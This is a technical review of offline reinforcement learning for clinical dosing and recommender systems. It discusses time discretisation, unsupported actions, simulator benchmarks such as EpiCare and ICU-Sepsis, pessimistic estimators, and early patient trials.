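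Such reversals are common in real records. Frost and colleagues examined 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and looked for dose changes that followed an abnormal glucose reading. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. If readings are equally likely at any moment, a reading and a dose change 14 minutes later fall into the same one-hour interval 77% of the time and the same four-hour interval 94% of the time. When they do, the conversion makes the reading look like a result of the dose change. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70% of the pairs, and more often with longer intervals.

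Frost and colleagues also forecast each policy's results with *fitted Q-evaluation*. This works like Q-learning, except that the target uses the action the new policy would take in the next state instead of the action with the highest estimate. The forecasts were fairly accurate on the unprocessed and ten-minute logs. On the two- and four-hour logs, they report that the forecast returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. At best, these policies matched the stand-in doctor.

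The evaluation missed the fault because it used the same converted log as the training. If that log makes extra insulin look harmful, the learner chooses lower doses, and the evaluation predicts from the same log that lower doses will keep glucose normal, which is false for the patient. Evaluating on new patients doesn't help if their records go through the same conversion. Frost and colleagues made forecasts for the starting states of patients they had not used in training, and the forecasts were still far too high.

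This fault is closer to confounding than to missing support, so a larger log or a stronger penalty on rare actions would not remove it. The effect may be smaller in a hospital, where more kinds of measurement could make up for some of the lost detail. The simulator also picks decision times at random, while real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

An analyst could instead average measurements and doses over the same interval, but this creates a different error. Some measurements come after the dose, so the recorded state already includes the dose's effect. This is why the AI Clinician's records seem to show vasopressors being given at normal blood pressure. Tang, Yao and colleagues examined this misalignment in sepsis research in *Off by a beat* (2026), which Frost and colleagues cite for the risk of look-ahead bias. The recommended repair is to use measurements from the preceding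 interval. Frost and colleagues did so, but their log still reversed cause and effect within intervals. Keeping the real decision times avoids both errors.

Shorter intervals should reduce the damage. Sun compared step lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* and found that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. The comparison relies on off-policy evaluation, so it can't show whether patients would do better.

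### How many patients a learner needs

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) tested offline learning with much smaller logs, on eight invented diseases. Each disease has hidden states with overlapping symptoms, and 16 treatments whose effects depend on the state. The aim is to reach remission within a few treatments. The maximum score is 100, random treatment scores about 0, and a stand-in for standard care scores 39. The stand-in chooses the treatment that works best on average, adjusts to the patient's responses, and avoids anything that would make a severe symptom worse.

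The log comes from a simulated randomised trial in which the treatment with the best average effect is eight times as likely to be assigned as the one with the worst. Every treatment has at least a 0.8% probability of being assigned, so all treatments have support in every state.

With 131,072 patients, conservative Q-learning scored 78.0, ordinary Q-learning 75.2, implicit Q-learning 72.5 and imitation 18.5. Ordinary Q-learning needed the fewest patients to beat standard care. It did so with 2,048, close to the 2,876 in the largest real trial of this design. Below 256 patients, it did worse than random treatment. Hargrave and colleagues attribute this poor result to overestimated rewards, which ordinary Q-learning has no way to correct.

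The log's coverage mattered even more than the algorithm. For one disease, Hargrave and colleagues also trained the methods on a log from standard care, which contains far less variety than the randomised trial. Ordinary Q-learning's score fell from 77 to −60, well below the 8 that random treatment scores. Conservative Q-learning fell from 79 to 54, still above standard care's 48, while implicit Q-learning scored 43. Because only the log changed, this is unusually direct evidence that missing support causes the failure and that pessimism limits it. But the comparison covers only one invented disease, with four training runs per method.

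Hargrave and colleagues then forecast each policy's score from another 131,072 simulated patients and compared the forecasts with the true scores. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in points.

| | Imitation | Ordinary Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 18.5 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 72.5 |
| Error, importance weighting | 2.3 | 35.4 | 37.7 | 37.1 |
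| Error, self-normalised weighting | 2.3 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 35.0 |
| Error, fitted outcome model | 12.3 | 93.5 | 106.4 | 46.9 |

The forecasts were good for imitation, which stays close to the log, but mostly poor for the policies worth adopting. For conservative Q-learning, the outcome model's typical error was larger than the whole range from 0 to 100. Self-normalised weighting had an error of 11 points, small enough to distinguish that policy from standard care, which scores 39 points lower. But for implicit Q-learning, the same estimator was off by 35 points, about as much as that policy's real advantage. An analyst without a simulator would not know which of these forecasts to trust. The test log was also about 45 times the size of the largest real trial of this kind.

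### A simulator built from hospital records

For sepsis, many researchers use a simulator estimated from the same data source as the AI Clinician. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, applied the AI Clinician's method to about 17,000 patients from MIMIC-III. Their simulator has 713 patient states and the usual 25 doses. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting, so a policy's value is its survival rate.

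A dose counts as supported in a state if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-dose pairs meet this threshold, or about three doses per state. For these, the simulator uses the observed frequencies of what happened next. For the rest, it uses a *mean rule*, which assigns an unsupported dose the average effect of the supported doses in that state.

Choudhary and colleagues adopted the mean rule for a practical reason, not as a medical claim. They regard unsupported doses as forbidden, but much learning software requires every action to be available in every state, so the rule effectively replaces a forbidden choice with a random permitted one. They considered sending the patient to the death state instead, but rejected this because learning curves would then mostly measure how fast an algorithm learns to avoid forbidden doses.

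The threshold of 20 replaced the AI Clinician's threshold of 5. In the simulator, the best policy saves 96% of patients with a threshold of 5 and 88% with a threshold of 20, compared with 77% in the real data. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the 96% comes from rare doses that happened to be followed by good outcomes. When they removed doses at random, the results varied more with the lower threshold, as one would expect if the policy relied on a few records of such doses.

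The simulator still invents outcomes when the threshold is raised. Under the mean rule, a policy that picks doses at random saves 78% of simulated patients, the same as the doctors. It chooses an unsupported dose in 86% of its decisions, and each time the simulator replaces that dose with one picked at random from those doctors commonly gave. If unsupported doses instead lead to death, the same policy saves 0.8%.

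### How far the records limit a policy's value

Neither figure is a good estimate of how a random policy would do. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* uses the two rules as the ends of an interval instead. Let $p_\pi$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ gives a patient at least one unsupported dose, and let $V_{\text{low}}(\pi)$ be the probability that a patient survives without ever receiving one. Both depend only on supported doses. The true survival rate is then

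$$V(\pi)=V_{\text{low}}(\pi)+p_\pi\,q$$

where $q$ is the survival rate among patients who receive an unsupported dose. The records do not determine $q$, but it has to lie between 0 and 1, so

$$V_{\text{low}}(\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi)\;\le\;V_{\text{low}}(\pi)+p_\pi$$

The lower end is the value if unsupported doses always cause death. The upper end is the value if they always save the patient, which is rarely believable.

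A tighter upper end requires assuming that giving an unsupported dose once, and then continuing with the policy, is no better on average than giving a random supported dose in that state. Under this assumption, called *no hidden benefit*, the mean-rule value is an upper bound. We can show this by starting with the mean rule everywhere and restoring the true effect of the first unsupported dose a patient receives, then the second, and so on. By assumption, no replacement can raise survival, and the process ends at the true value.

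The table gives the interval for some policies in the simulator.

| Policy | Lower end | Upper end, no hidden benefit | Upper end, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy with supported doses | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, masked | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, unmasked | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Conservative Q-learning, unmasked | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
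| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random doses | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

One policy certainly beats another if its lower end exceeds the other's upper end. Without the assumption, no policy in the comparison certainly beats random doses or even the doctors, because the doctors' upper end of 89.2% is above the best policy's 87.5%. The doctors' interval is wide because they also gave unusual doses, to 48% of patients at some point. Their lower end of 42% isn't a forecast, since real survival in the source data was 77%.

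*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* reports the same test for 50 policies on each of 50 simulated logs. Without the assumption, 53.5% of all comparisons stand, but nearly all of those involve two policies that never leave the supported doses. When at least one policy does leave them, only 6.6% of comparisons stand.

The proportion is so low because the policies are nearly equal in value. In a smaller comparison, the 13 learned policies that use only supported doses save between 77.7% and 80.3% of patients. A policy that gives an unsupported dose to just 4% of patients has an interval about 4 points wide, more than the 2.6 points between the best and worst of the 13.

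If we assume that unsupported doses have no hidden benefit, 46.3% of the affected comparisons hold, but many only barely. The figure drops to 24.9% if those doses have a tenth of their largest possible hidden benefit. For unmasked batch-constrained learning, that tenth amounts to less than half a percentage point of survival.

### What masking changes

Batch-constrained Q-learning is designed to avoid unsupported actions, but the unmasked version still chooses them in 3.4% of decisions, affecting 13% of patients. One likely reason is that the simulated doctors in its training log also give unsupported doses, so a dose can appear in the log and still fall below the simulator's threshold for support. The masked version limits the final choice to doses above that threshold.

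Under the mean rule, the masked version saves 80.3% of patients and the unmasked version saves 80.2%, so masking seems to make no difference. If unsupported doses cause death, the masked version still saves 80.3%, but the unmasked version saves 70.5%. The masked version is certain to save more patients only if unsupported doses have no hidden benefit. If they do, the unmasked version could save up to 83.8%.

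A simulator of this type also can't show how much benefit is lost by restricting a policy to supported doses. Under the mean rule, replacing every unsupported dose with a random supported one leaves a policy's value unchanged, so the restriction never lowers the best achievable score. It also never lowers that score if unsupported doses cause death in the simulator. The simulator would therefore show no loss from the restriction even if some neglected drug were excellent.

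A simulator whose outcomes don't depend on the log can show how much worse a policy does when it is limited to supported treatments. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* includes tests in an artificial sepsis simulator with 606 states and eight treatments, where death scores −1 and discharge +1. In one test, the simulated doctors rarely gave vasopressors, although these could help. The best possible policy scored 0.44, while the best policy limited to supported treatments scored 0.32. When the doctors withheld antibiotics instead, the difference between these two scores was 0.50.

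### Checking the intervals against the truth

The same simulator can test whether the intervals rank treatments correctly. When the method was given exact outcome probabilities for the supported treatments, all 152,237 comparisons it certified were correct, including the 41,907 that relied on the no-hidden-benefit assumption. This is partly because the simulated doctors usually chose the best treatment in most of these tests, so the unsupported treatments were mainly worse ones. In randomly generated problems where the researchers deliberately made neglected actions beneficial, 68% of the claims that relied on the assumption were wrong.

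Real benchmarks have to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of records. With estimated probabilities, 10.6% of the certified comparisons in the artificial sepsis simulator were wrong. Most of the errors involved two policies that used only supported treatments, so they came from noise in the estimates, not from the invented outcomes. With 2,000 to 10,000 patients, statistically valid margins for this noise cover 94% of the possible range of values, and no comparison can be certified.

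### What the simulators leave out

All these simulators omit much of what makes hospital decisions hard. Hargrave and colleagues expect real diseases to be harder than their invented ones, and treat their results as an upper limit on what the methods would achieve in practice. That is plausible for forecast accuracy, but less clear for the amount of data needed. EpiCare generates treatment effects at random, so what a learner finds out about one drug doesn't apply to similar ones. Developers working with real drugs can use pharmacology to rule out many policies before training starts.

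Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from ICU-Sepsis. For example, a policy in their simulator can change a vasopressor dose abruptly at every step, but such changes can disturb a real patient's blood pressure or heart rhythm. The simulator also inherits any confounding in the hospital records, and simulating more patients will not reveal it.

The diabetes and EpiCare experiments provide little evidence about confounding, because the programs that generated their logs did not respond to unrecorded signs of illness. In one test on the artificial sepsis simulator, researchers left diabetes out of the recorded state, although the simulated doctors took it into account. This confounding raised the share of certified comparisons that were wrong from 7.5% to 43.7%. Unsupported treatments barely mattered in that test, since the best policy gained at most 0.001 from them.

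## Recommender systems: experiments on logged clicks and simulated users

Recommender systems choose which products, songs or videos to show people. A sepsis policy chooses among 25 doses, while a recommender may have a million items, so most items have little or no support in the logs for any given user. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers usually treat each recommendation as a separate decision. This simplifies importance weighting, because each weight is a single ratio instead of a product over a whole sequence of decisions, as it is for a patient's hospital stay. But treating recommendations separately can mislead if one recommendation changes what the user wants next.

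Software also chooses what to recommend, so a company can log every input it used, which limits confounding. The company can log the probability of each choice too, as ZOZOTOWN did, but many public datasets lack these probabilities.

### Items that the old policy never showed

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied what happens when the old policy gives some items zero probability, which they call deficient support. The average error of an importance-weighted estimate is then

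$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\text{IW}}(\pi)\big]-V(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{a:\,\beta(a\mid s)=0}\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)\Big]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the true average reward. Since unsupported items count as zero, the policy looks worse than it is if rewards run from 0 to 1, and better than it is if they run from −1 to 0.

Suppose a good policy shows only supported items and earns −0.1 on average. A bad policy earns −0.7, because 65% of the time it shows unsupported items that each earn −1. The estimate omits those losses, so it gives the bad policy −0.05 and ranks it above the good one. More data of the same kind would only make this ranking more certain. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the reward lost by choosing the wrong policy can be as large as the range of rewards multiplied by the largest share of choices that any candidate policy gives to unsupported items.

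The simplest of the three remedies compared is to restrict the actions, by setting the probability of unsupported items to zero and scaling up the rest. The policy can then never show an unsupported item, even if similar items did well with similar users. It also has to calculate the old policy's probabilities every time it makes a recommendation, which after several rounds of retraining means running a series of old policies.

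Another remedy is to extrapolate rewards, which means assuming a reward for each unsupported item and adding it to the estimate. A cautious analyst assumes the lowest possible reward, while a less cautious one uses a fitted model's prediction, as the doubly robust estimator does automatically.

The remaining remedy is to restrict the policies, by allowing only those that choose unsupported items at most, say, 10% of the time. Checking this directly would require going through every item for every user, but there is a shortcut:

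$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_i w_i\Big]=1-\text{(share of unsupported choices)}$$

In an earlier example, a policy put half its probability on an action that was never logged. The effective sample size did not reveal the problem, but the average weight does, because it is one half instead of one. This check needs a fairly large log, though. If the rarest supported item has a logging probability of 1%, estimating the unsupported share to within five percentage points can take up to about 150,000 records.

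Sachdeva and colleagues enforce the limit by adding a constant to every reward before training. A higher constant favors logged items more strongly. They try several constants and pick one using an estimate of how well rarely logged actions perform.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on two tasks where the right answers are known. In one, a policy gives a photograph one of ten labels and earns 1 if the label is correct. The other uses credit-card records, in which 20 features describe the situation and eight more serve as the rewards of eight actions. The old policy labelled 57% of test photographs correctly and earned 0.71 on the credit-card task. The researchers removed support for any action that the old policy chose with a probability below 1%, and varied how many actions this affected by making that policy more or less concentrated.

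Restricting the policies worked well on both tasks. Accuracy on photographs was 88.4% when 43% of actions lacked support and 84.7% when 81% did. The average credit-card reward fell from 0.793 with full support to 0.759 with 80% of actions unsupported. The doubly robust method also did well, but it got much worse when Sachdeva and colleagues hid features from its reward model. Restricting the actions did poorly, and they suspect that it often removed the best ones.

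These tasks are easier than recommending items from a catalogue. If the logs lack support for a label on one photograph of a cat, they probably have support for it on another, so a network can learn from similar cases. The logs offer no such evidence about a song that the system has never played to anyone.

### Policies that avoid the log

Importance weighting can also fail when every item has support. Suppose a shop scores a click as 0 and a display without a click as −1. A flexible policy can learn to give zero probability to the item shown to each visitor who didn't click. Every term in the estimate is then zero, the highest possible score, even though the policy has only learned to avoid those logged choices. Sachdeva and colleagues call this *propensity overfitting* and trace the idea to work by Swaminathan and Joachims. This overfitting happens because adding a constant to every reward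 can change which policy gets the highest estimate, although it should make no difference.

Scoring a click as 1 and no click as 0 produces the opposite error. On ZOZOTOWN's random log, a policy that memorised every visitor who clicked and showed each of them the item they had clicked would have an estimated click rate of 80 × 0.35% = 28%.

Keeping the average weight close to one prevents the first error, because a policy that avoids the logged actions has an average weight near zero. The second error can still occur, because the memorising policy can spread its remaining choices so that its average weight is exactly one while its estimate stays at 28%. Evaluating the policy on separate visitors would reveal this error.

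Sachdeva and colleagues tested the effect of the reward scale by shifting rewards from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Ordinary importance weighting then performed much worse, while restricting the policies still worked well. The test does not show how much of the decline came from overfitting, because many actions in these logs lacked support and the shift also makes unsupported actions look good.

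### Lower bounds on click rates

Many recommenders instead fit a model of click rates and show the item with the highest prediction. Because they choose among so many items, they are especially prone to the optimizer's curse. Suppose a site has shown each of 10,000 items 100 times, and every item has a true click rate of 1%. There is a more than 99% chance that the highest recorded rate is at least 6%.

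A pessimistic click model ranks items by a lower bound instead. The bound is easy to compute for ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small. If $x$ describes a user and an item, and the rows of $X$ describe the logged displays, the bound is

$$L(x)=x^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\,\sigma\sqrt{x^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the fitted coefficients, σ is the noise in the outcomes, λ controls how strongly the model shrinks its coefficients, and α sets the degree of caution. The square root is large for combinations unlike those in the log. If the only feature is the item's identity, the square root equals $1/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$ for an item with $n$ displays. The penalty covers uncertainty about the coefficients, but not the error from using a linear model when the true relationship isn't linear.

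Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, report that earlier work with Bayesian bounds of this kind consistently improved single recommendations. They extend the idea to ranked lists, where there are too many possible actions to estimate each one. A site with 1,000 items can make about 10³⁰ different ranked lists of ten.

Click models make this manageable by describing how people read a list. In the *cascade model*, a user reads from the top and stops at the first attractive item. If item $a$ attracts the user with probability $\theta_a$, the chance of a click on a list of $K$ items is

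$$V=1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-\theta_{a_k})$$

Replacing each $\theta_a$ with a lower bound gives a lower bound for the list, so 1,000 item bounds cover all 10³⁰ lists. Cief and colleagues do the same for a model in which users may continue after a click, and for one in which the chance of noticing an item depends only on its position. They assume the analyst knows how position affects behaviour.

The bound for each item comes from either Hoeffding's inequality, as in the hospital example, or a Bayesian method that starts from the typical click rate across items. Suppose one item has one click in one display, and another has 500 clicks in 1,000 displays. If the typical click rate is 10% and the analyst gives it the weight of ten earlier displays, the Bayesian bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.03 for the first item and 0.47 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

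Cief and colleagues found that their method beat importance weighting and ordinary click models on four real ranking datasets. They expect good items to have tight bounds because deployed systems already tend to show them often. This is less true of new items. The method's click models treat each item's appeal as independent of the rest of the list, so ten nearly identical videos can score as well as ten varied ones.

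### When caution narrows what users see

Popular items have the most records, so a penalty for uncertainty favours them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, argue that this harms users by showing them the same kinds of content again and again. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.)

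They first looked at logs from a video app (322 million events) and a music service (1.09 billion events). They measured repetition for each user and day by dividing the number of views by the number of different categories or artists. In nearly every group of similarly active users, those with more repetition were less likely to return the next day. This fits their argument, but people who are losing interest in a service may also explore it less, so the logs do not prove that repetition drives users away.

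Gao and colleagues then trained policies on KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Its test set is unusual because 1,411 users watched nearly all of 3,327 videos. Researchers can therefore look up how a user responded to almost any recommendation. The reward is the time spent watching divided by the video's length. A simulated session ends after 30 videos, or earlier if the policy repeats a category within a few recommendations.

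The experiments started from MOPO, which learns a model of users and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. As the penalty increased, users watched more of each video, but more of the recommendations came from the most popular categories.

To counteract this, their method, DORL, adds a second term to the reward. It favours situations in which the old system had recommended a wide variety of videos, and penalises those in which it nearly always made the same choice. This is also a form of caution, because a log with little variety contains little evidence about the alternatives.

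*ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used the same test and added a policy trained on the true viewing times. The table combines its own results with those it repeats from Gao and colleagues.

| Method | Total reward | Reward per video | Videos per session | Share from popular categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 2.1 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 67% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 2.5 | 0.68 | 3.2 | 39% |
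| User model, no penalty | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 | 36% |
| MOPO | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 | 48% |
| DORL | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 38% |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 1.23 | 27.0 | 44% |
| Trained on true viewing times | 36.7 | 1.56 | 23.6 | 56% |

The penalty in MOPO raised the reward per video by 16% but shortened sessions by 18%, so the total reward fell slightly. That fall is well within the variation between training rounds. On a second dataset, KuaiRand, the total was the same with and without the penalty. The narrowing effect therefore does occur in this test, but it reduces the total reward very little.

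The researchers also wrote the rule that ends a session, so the shorter sessions are not evidence that real users would leave. The share of popular categories doesn't track the harm very well either. The policy trained on true viewing times relied on popular categories more than MOPO did and still earned three times as much reward. Repetition within a few videos ends a session, and a policy can avoid it by alternating between popular categories.

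The very low scores of batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning are also weak evidence about pessimism. Gao and colleagues explain that these methods had to learn the exit rule from sparse logs, while the methods with a user model could train on as many simulated sessions as they needed.

### Better estimates instead of larger penalties

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the lost performance to inaccurate reward estimates. On KuaiRec, DORL earns 56% as much reward as the policy trained on true viewing times, while their own method, ROLeR, earns 90%.

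ROLeR predicts a user's response to a video by finding similar users in the log and averaging their responses. It also applies an uncertainty penalty, which reduces the predicted reward when the nearest users are not very similar. To test each part separately, Zhang and colleagues started from an improved version of DORL that scored 24.4. Replacing only the uncertainty penalty gave 23.5, replacing only the reward estimates gave 30.7, and replacing both gave 33.2. Most of the gain came from the better reward estimates, though the new penalty helped when combined with them.

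KuaiRec is well suited to this approach because its training log covers 16% of all user–video pairs, with an average of nearly 1,200 records per video. On KuaiRand, whose training log covers only 0.7% of pairs, ROLeR raised the total from 11.9 to 13.5, while the policy trained on the test rewards reached 14.4. The KuaiRand result is also less certain because the test users did not respond to every video, and a model fills in the missing responses. Where no similar user has seen an item, there are no neighbours' responses to average.

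Results on two other datasets in the study, one of coat ratings and one of music ratings, also suggest that caution does not always help. Every session reached the full 30 items, so repetition did not end any of them early. A simple optimistic rule, which picks the item with the highest upper bound, scored slightly higher than MOPO, which penalizes uncertainty, on both the coats (73.7 against 71.2) and the music (66.8 against 65.5).

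### Training with a million items

Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, argue that with very large catalogues, the difficulty of training matters more than the accuracy of the estimate of a policy's value. Training usually improves a policy through many small changes. They show that training that maximizes an importance-weighted estimate can stay stuck at a poor policy for a number of steps proportional to the number of items. The number of policies that no small change can improve may grow exponentially.

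They recommend maximising a weighted log-likelihood instead:

$$\frac1n\sum_i g_i\ln\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Weighted log-likelihood trains the policy to imitate logged choices, with a larger weight $g_i$ for choices that earned more. For a common type of linear policy, the objective has no suboptimal local maxima where training could get stuck. Aouali and Sakhi compared the two approaches on datasets of films (60,000 items), streaming (200,000) and books (1 million). The weighted log-likelihood methods produced better policies on all three and were much less sensitive to training settings. These methods estimate a policy's value very poorly, so an analyst would still need another method to decide whether to use the trained policy.

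Part of their advantage may come from staying close to the old policy rather than from easier training. If the weight is the reward, the ideal policy chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its probability under the old policy, so it never chooses an unsupported item. Aouali and Sakhi give an example with three items whose average rewards are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, where the old policy shows the worst one 99.5% of the time. With this weighting, the ideal policy would still show the worst item 98% of the time, even with unlimited data. Dividing the weights by the old policy's probabilities, with a lower limit on the divisor, reduces this pull towards past choices.

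Aouali and Sakhi also found that restricting a policy to supported items made training more stable and improved the result. Sachdeva and colleagues had found the opposite, but with only eight or ten actions. With so few actions, the search is already easy, and the restriction can readily exclude the best one. With a million items, a smaller search may be worth occasionally excluding a good item.

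### Systems that recommend in two stages

Large platforms usually recommend in two stages. A *candidate generator* selects a manageable set of items, and a *ranker* chooses among them. A new generator can therefore offer the ranker items that the old system never made available. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, proposes a way to choose between such systems offline. It scores each candidate policy by

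$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)-\lambda B(\pi),\qquad B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^2}{\beta(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

where $a$ now stands for a generator and an item together. The *support burden* $B$ is the average squared importance weight. It is 1 for a copy of the old policy, and 80 for a policy that always picks a single item when the log comes from ZOZOTOWN's random policy. With full support, the effective sample size is roughly the size of the log divided by $B$.

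In four sets of simulations, CASP chose policies with an average value of 0.715 and a burden of 27. Choosing by estimated value alone gave a value of 0.718 and a burden of 31, and the method with the highest value reached 0.722 with a burden of 39. Caution therefore lowered the value only slightly, but it didn't produce better recommendations. Chapagain also proves that, with exact values and burdens, the loss from the penalty is at most λ times the burden of the best policy. With λ = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is uninformative once that burden reaches 20, because it is then at least 1, the largest possible loss.

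The contrast was much larger on MovieLens 1M, a set of film ratings. The dataset does not record which films people were shown, so Chapagain built an artificial two-stage logging policy around the ratings. Choosing by estimated value alone gave a policy with a forecast of 0.888 and a burden of about 660 million. CASP's choice had a forecast of 0.831 and a burden of about 40. The first burden is so large because the calculation replaces zero probabilities with one in a billion, but about 65% of that policy's choices did lack support.

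The effective sample size was higher for the unsupported policy (352) than for CASP's (213), so an analyst relying on it would have trusted the wrong forecast more.

Nobody knows which of the two policies would please viewers more. The forecast of 0.888 depends on a reward model for about two thirds of the policy's choices. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the policy's true value could fall anywhere in a range about 0.65 wide because of those choices alone. That range is more than ten times the gap between the two forecasts.

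## Live tests in hospitals and on recommendation platforms

Testing a policy on real patients or users produces the outcomes that a log lacks, but few medical policies are tested this way. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. Only three included a prospective trial on people, two others ran the policy in a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on old records. Online platforms routinely test new policies on users, but outsiders see only the results that companies choose to publish.

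### Three trials on patients

The three trials covered insulin for type 2 diabetes, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. None was about sepsis, although at least 14 of the 50 studies were.

The insulin system, RL-DITR, used hospital records to learn a model of how patients respond to insulin, then used the model to search for better doses. In a trial its developers reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, 16 hospital patients received insulin according to the system's recommendations. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had a severe episode of low glucose.

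There was no comparison group, so the fall in glucose is weak evidence that the system doses insulin better than doctors do. Patients who enter hospital with high glucose usually improve under any competent treatment. The absence of severe episodes is also limited evidence of safety, because a group of 16 would have about a 5% chance of having none even if they affected 17% of patients.

The brain stimulation trial was even smaller, with four patients. The learned controller adjusted the strength of stimulation from moment to moment and controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation while using less energy. The researchers' off-policy estimates also ranked the controllers accurately. This is rare evidence from real patients that such estimates can work, but the setting is favourable. Stimulation takes effect quickly, so researchers can compare several controllers in the same patient,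 which isn't possible in sepsis research when the outcome is survival.

The incontinence trial, published in February 2026, was a pilot feasibility study. Researchers use such studies mainly to find out whether a treatment is practical enough to justify a larger trial.

### The AI Clinician after 2018

Three of the five researchers behind the AI Clinician later helped check its recommendations for obvious dangers. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazards, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated or giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure, and counted them in past patient records from MIMIC-III. Doctors' decisions were hazardous by these definitions in 21,489 of 984,269 cases, or about 2.2%. The AI Clinician's recommendations were hazardous in 20,079 cases, about 7%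 fewer. After the researchers retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each hazard, the count fell to 18,929, about 12% below the doctors'.

That further reduction is unsurprising, because the penalty targeted the same four hazards that the researchers then counted. The hazard labels are also debatable. When blood pressure was very low, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 54% of the time. They did this more often for patients with low organ-failure scores and low lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, recommending treatment more often would not necessarily be safer.

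The study's value estimates are hard to believe. They were 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the rewards for survival and death are still +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 means almost no patients die and 0 means half of the doctors' patients die, whereas mortality in the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III data was about 22%.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether doctors would follow the AI Clinician's advice. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients described on a screen. Some cases came with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had prescribed, some with the AI Clinician's dose, and some with that dose plus a list of the features that had influenced it.

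The AI Clinician's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with no advice. Adding the explanation made no real difference (85 ml). Other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 ml, which was not statistically significant. Doctors who were more enthusiastic about AI or rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the advice more closely.

These results matter for a common safeguard, in which the system recommends and the doctor decides. The experiment could not show whether doctors reject bad advice, since nobody knows the right doses for these patients. But Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. When doctors partly follow the advice, the hospital is also running a mixture of their policy and the system's. If a doctor would have given 100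 ml per hour and the system recommends 300, the patient might receive 190. An off-policy estimate for the AI Clinician alone does not measure how well that mixture works.

Neither study involved treating patients. The developers planned further work, called XP1 and XP2, to test the system in shadow mode and at the bedside. In shadow mode, a system makes recommendations from live data, but the treating doctors don't see them. This can reveal practical faults, such as reliance on laboratory results that arrive too late, but it cannot show whether the recommendations improve survival. Nagendran and colleagues described a prospective evaluation as ongoing in 2023.

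### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) with norepinephrine first. If that isn't enough, guidelines recommend adding a second drug, vasopressin, but they give no evidence-based threshold for when to start it. The 2025 OVISS study used reinforcement learning to learn a rule for this decision from the records of more than 14,000 patients. The rule started vasopressin earlier and more often than doctors did. Patients whose treatment resembled the rule had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital compared with other patients (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

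This comparison can be confounded in the same way as the claim that mortality was lowest when doctors gave the doses the AI Clinician recommended. Doctors give more norepinephrine when shock gets worse, so patients who start vasopressin at a high norepinephrine dose tend to be sicker. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* describes an observational analysis with this problem. Patients who started vasopressin at 28 μg of norepinephrine per minute had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9. But the time since shock began made no significant difference once the researchers adjusted for norepinephrine dose and lactate.

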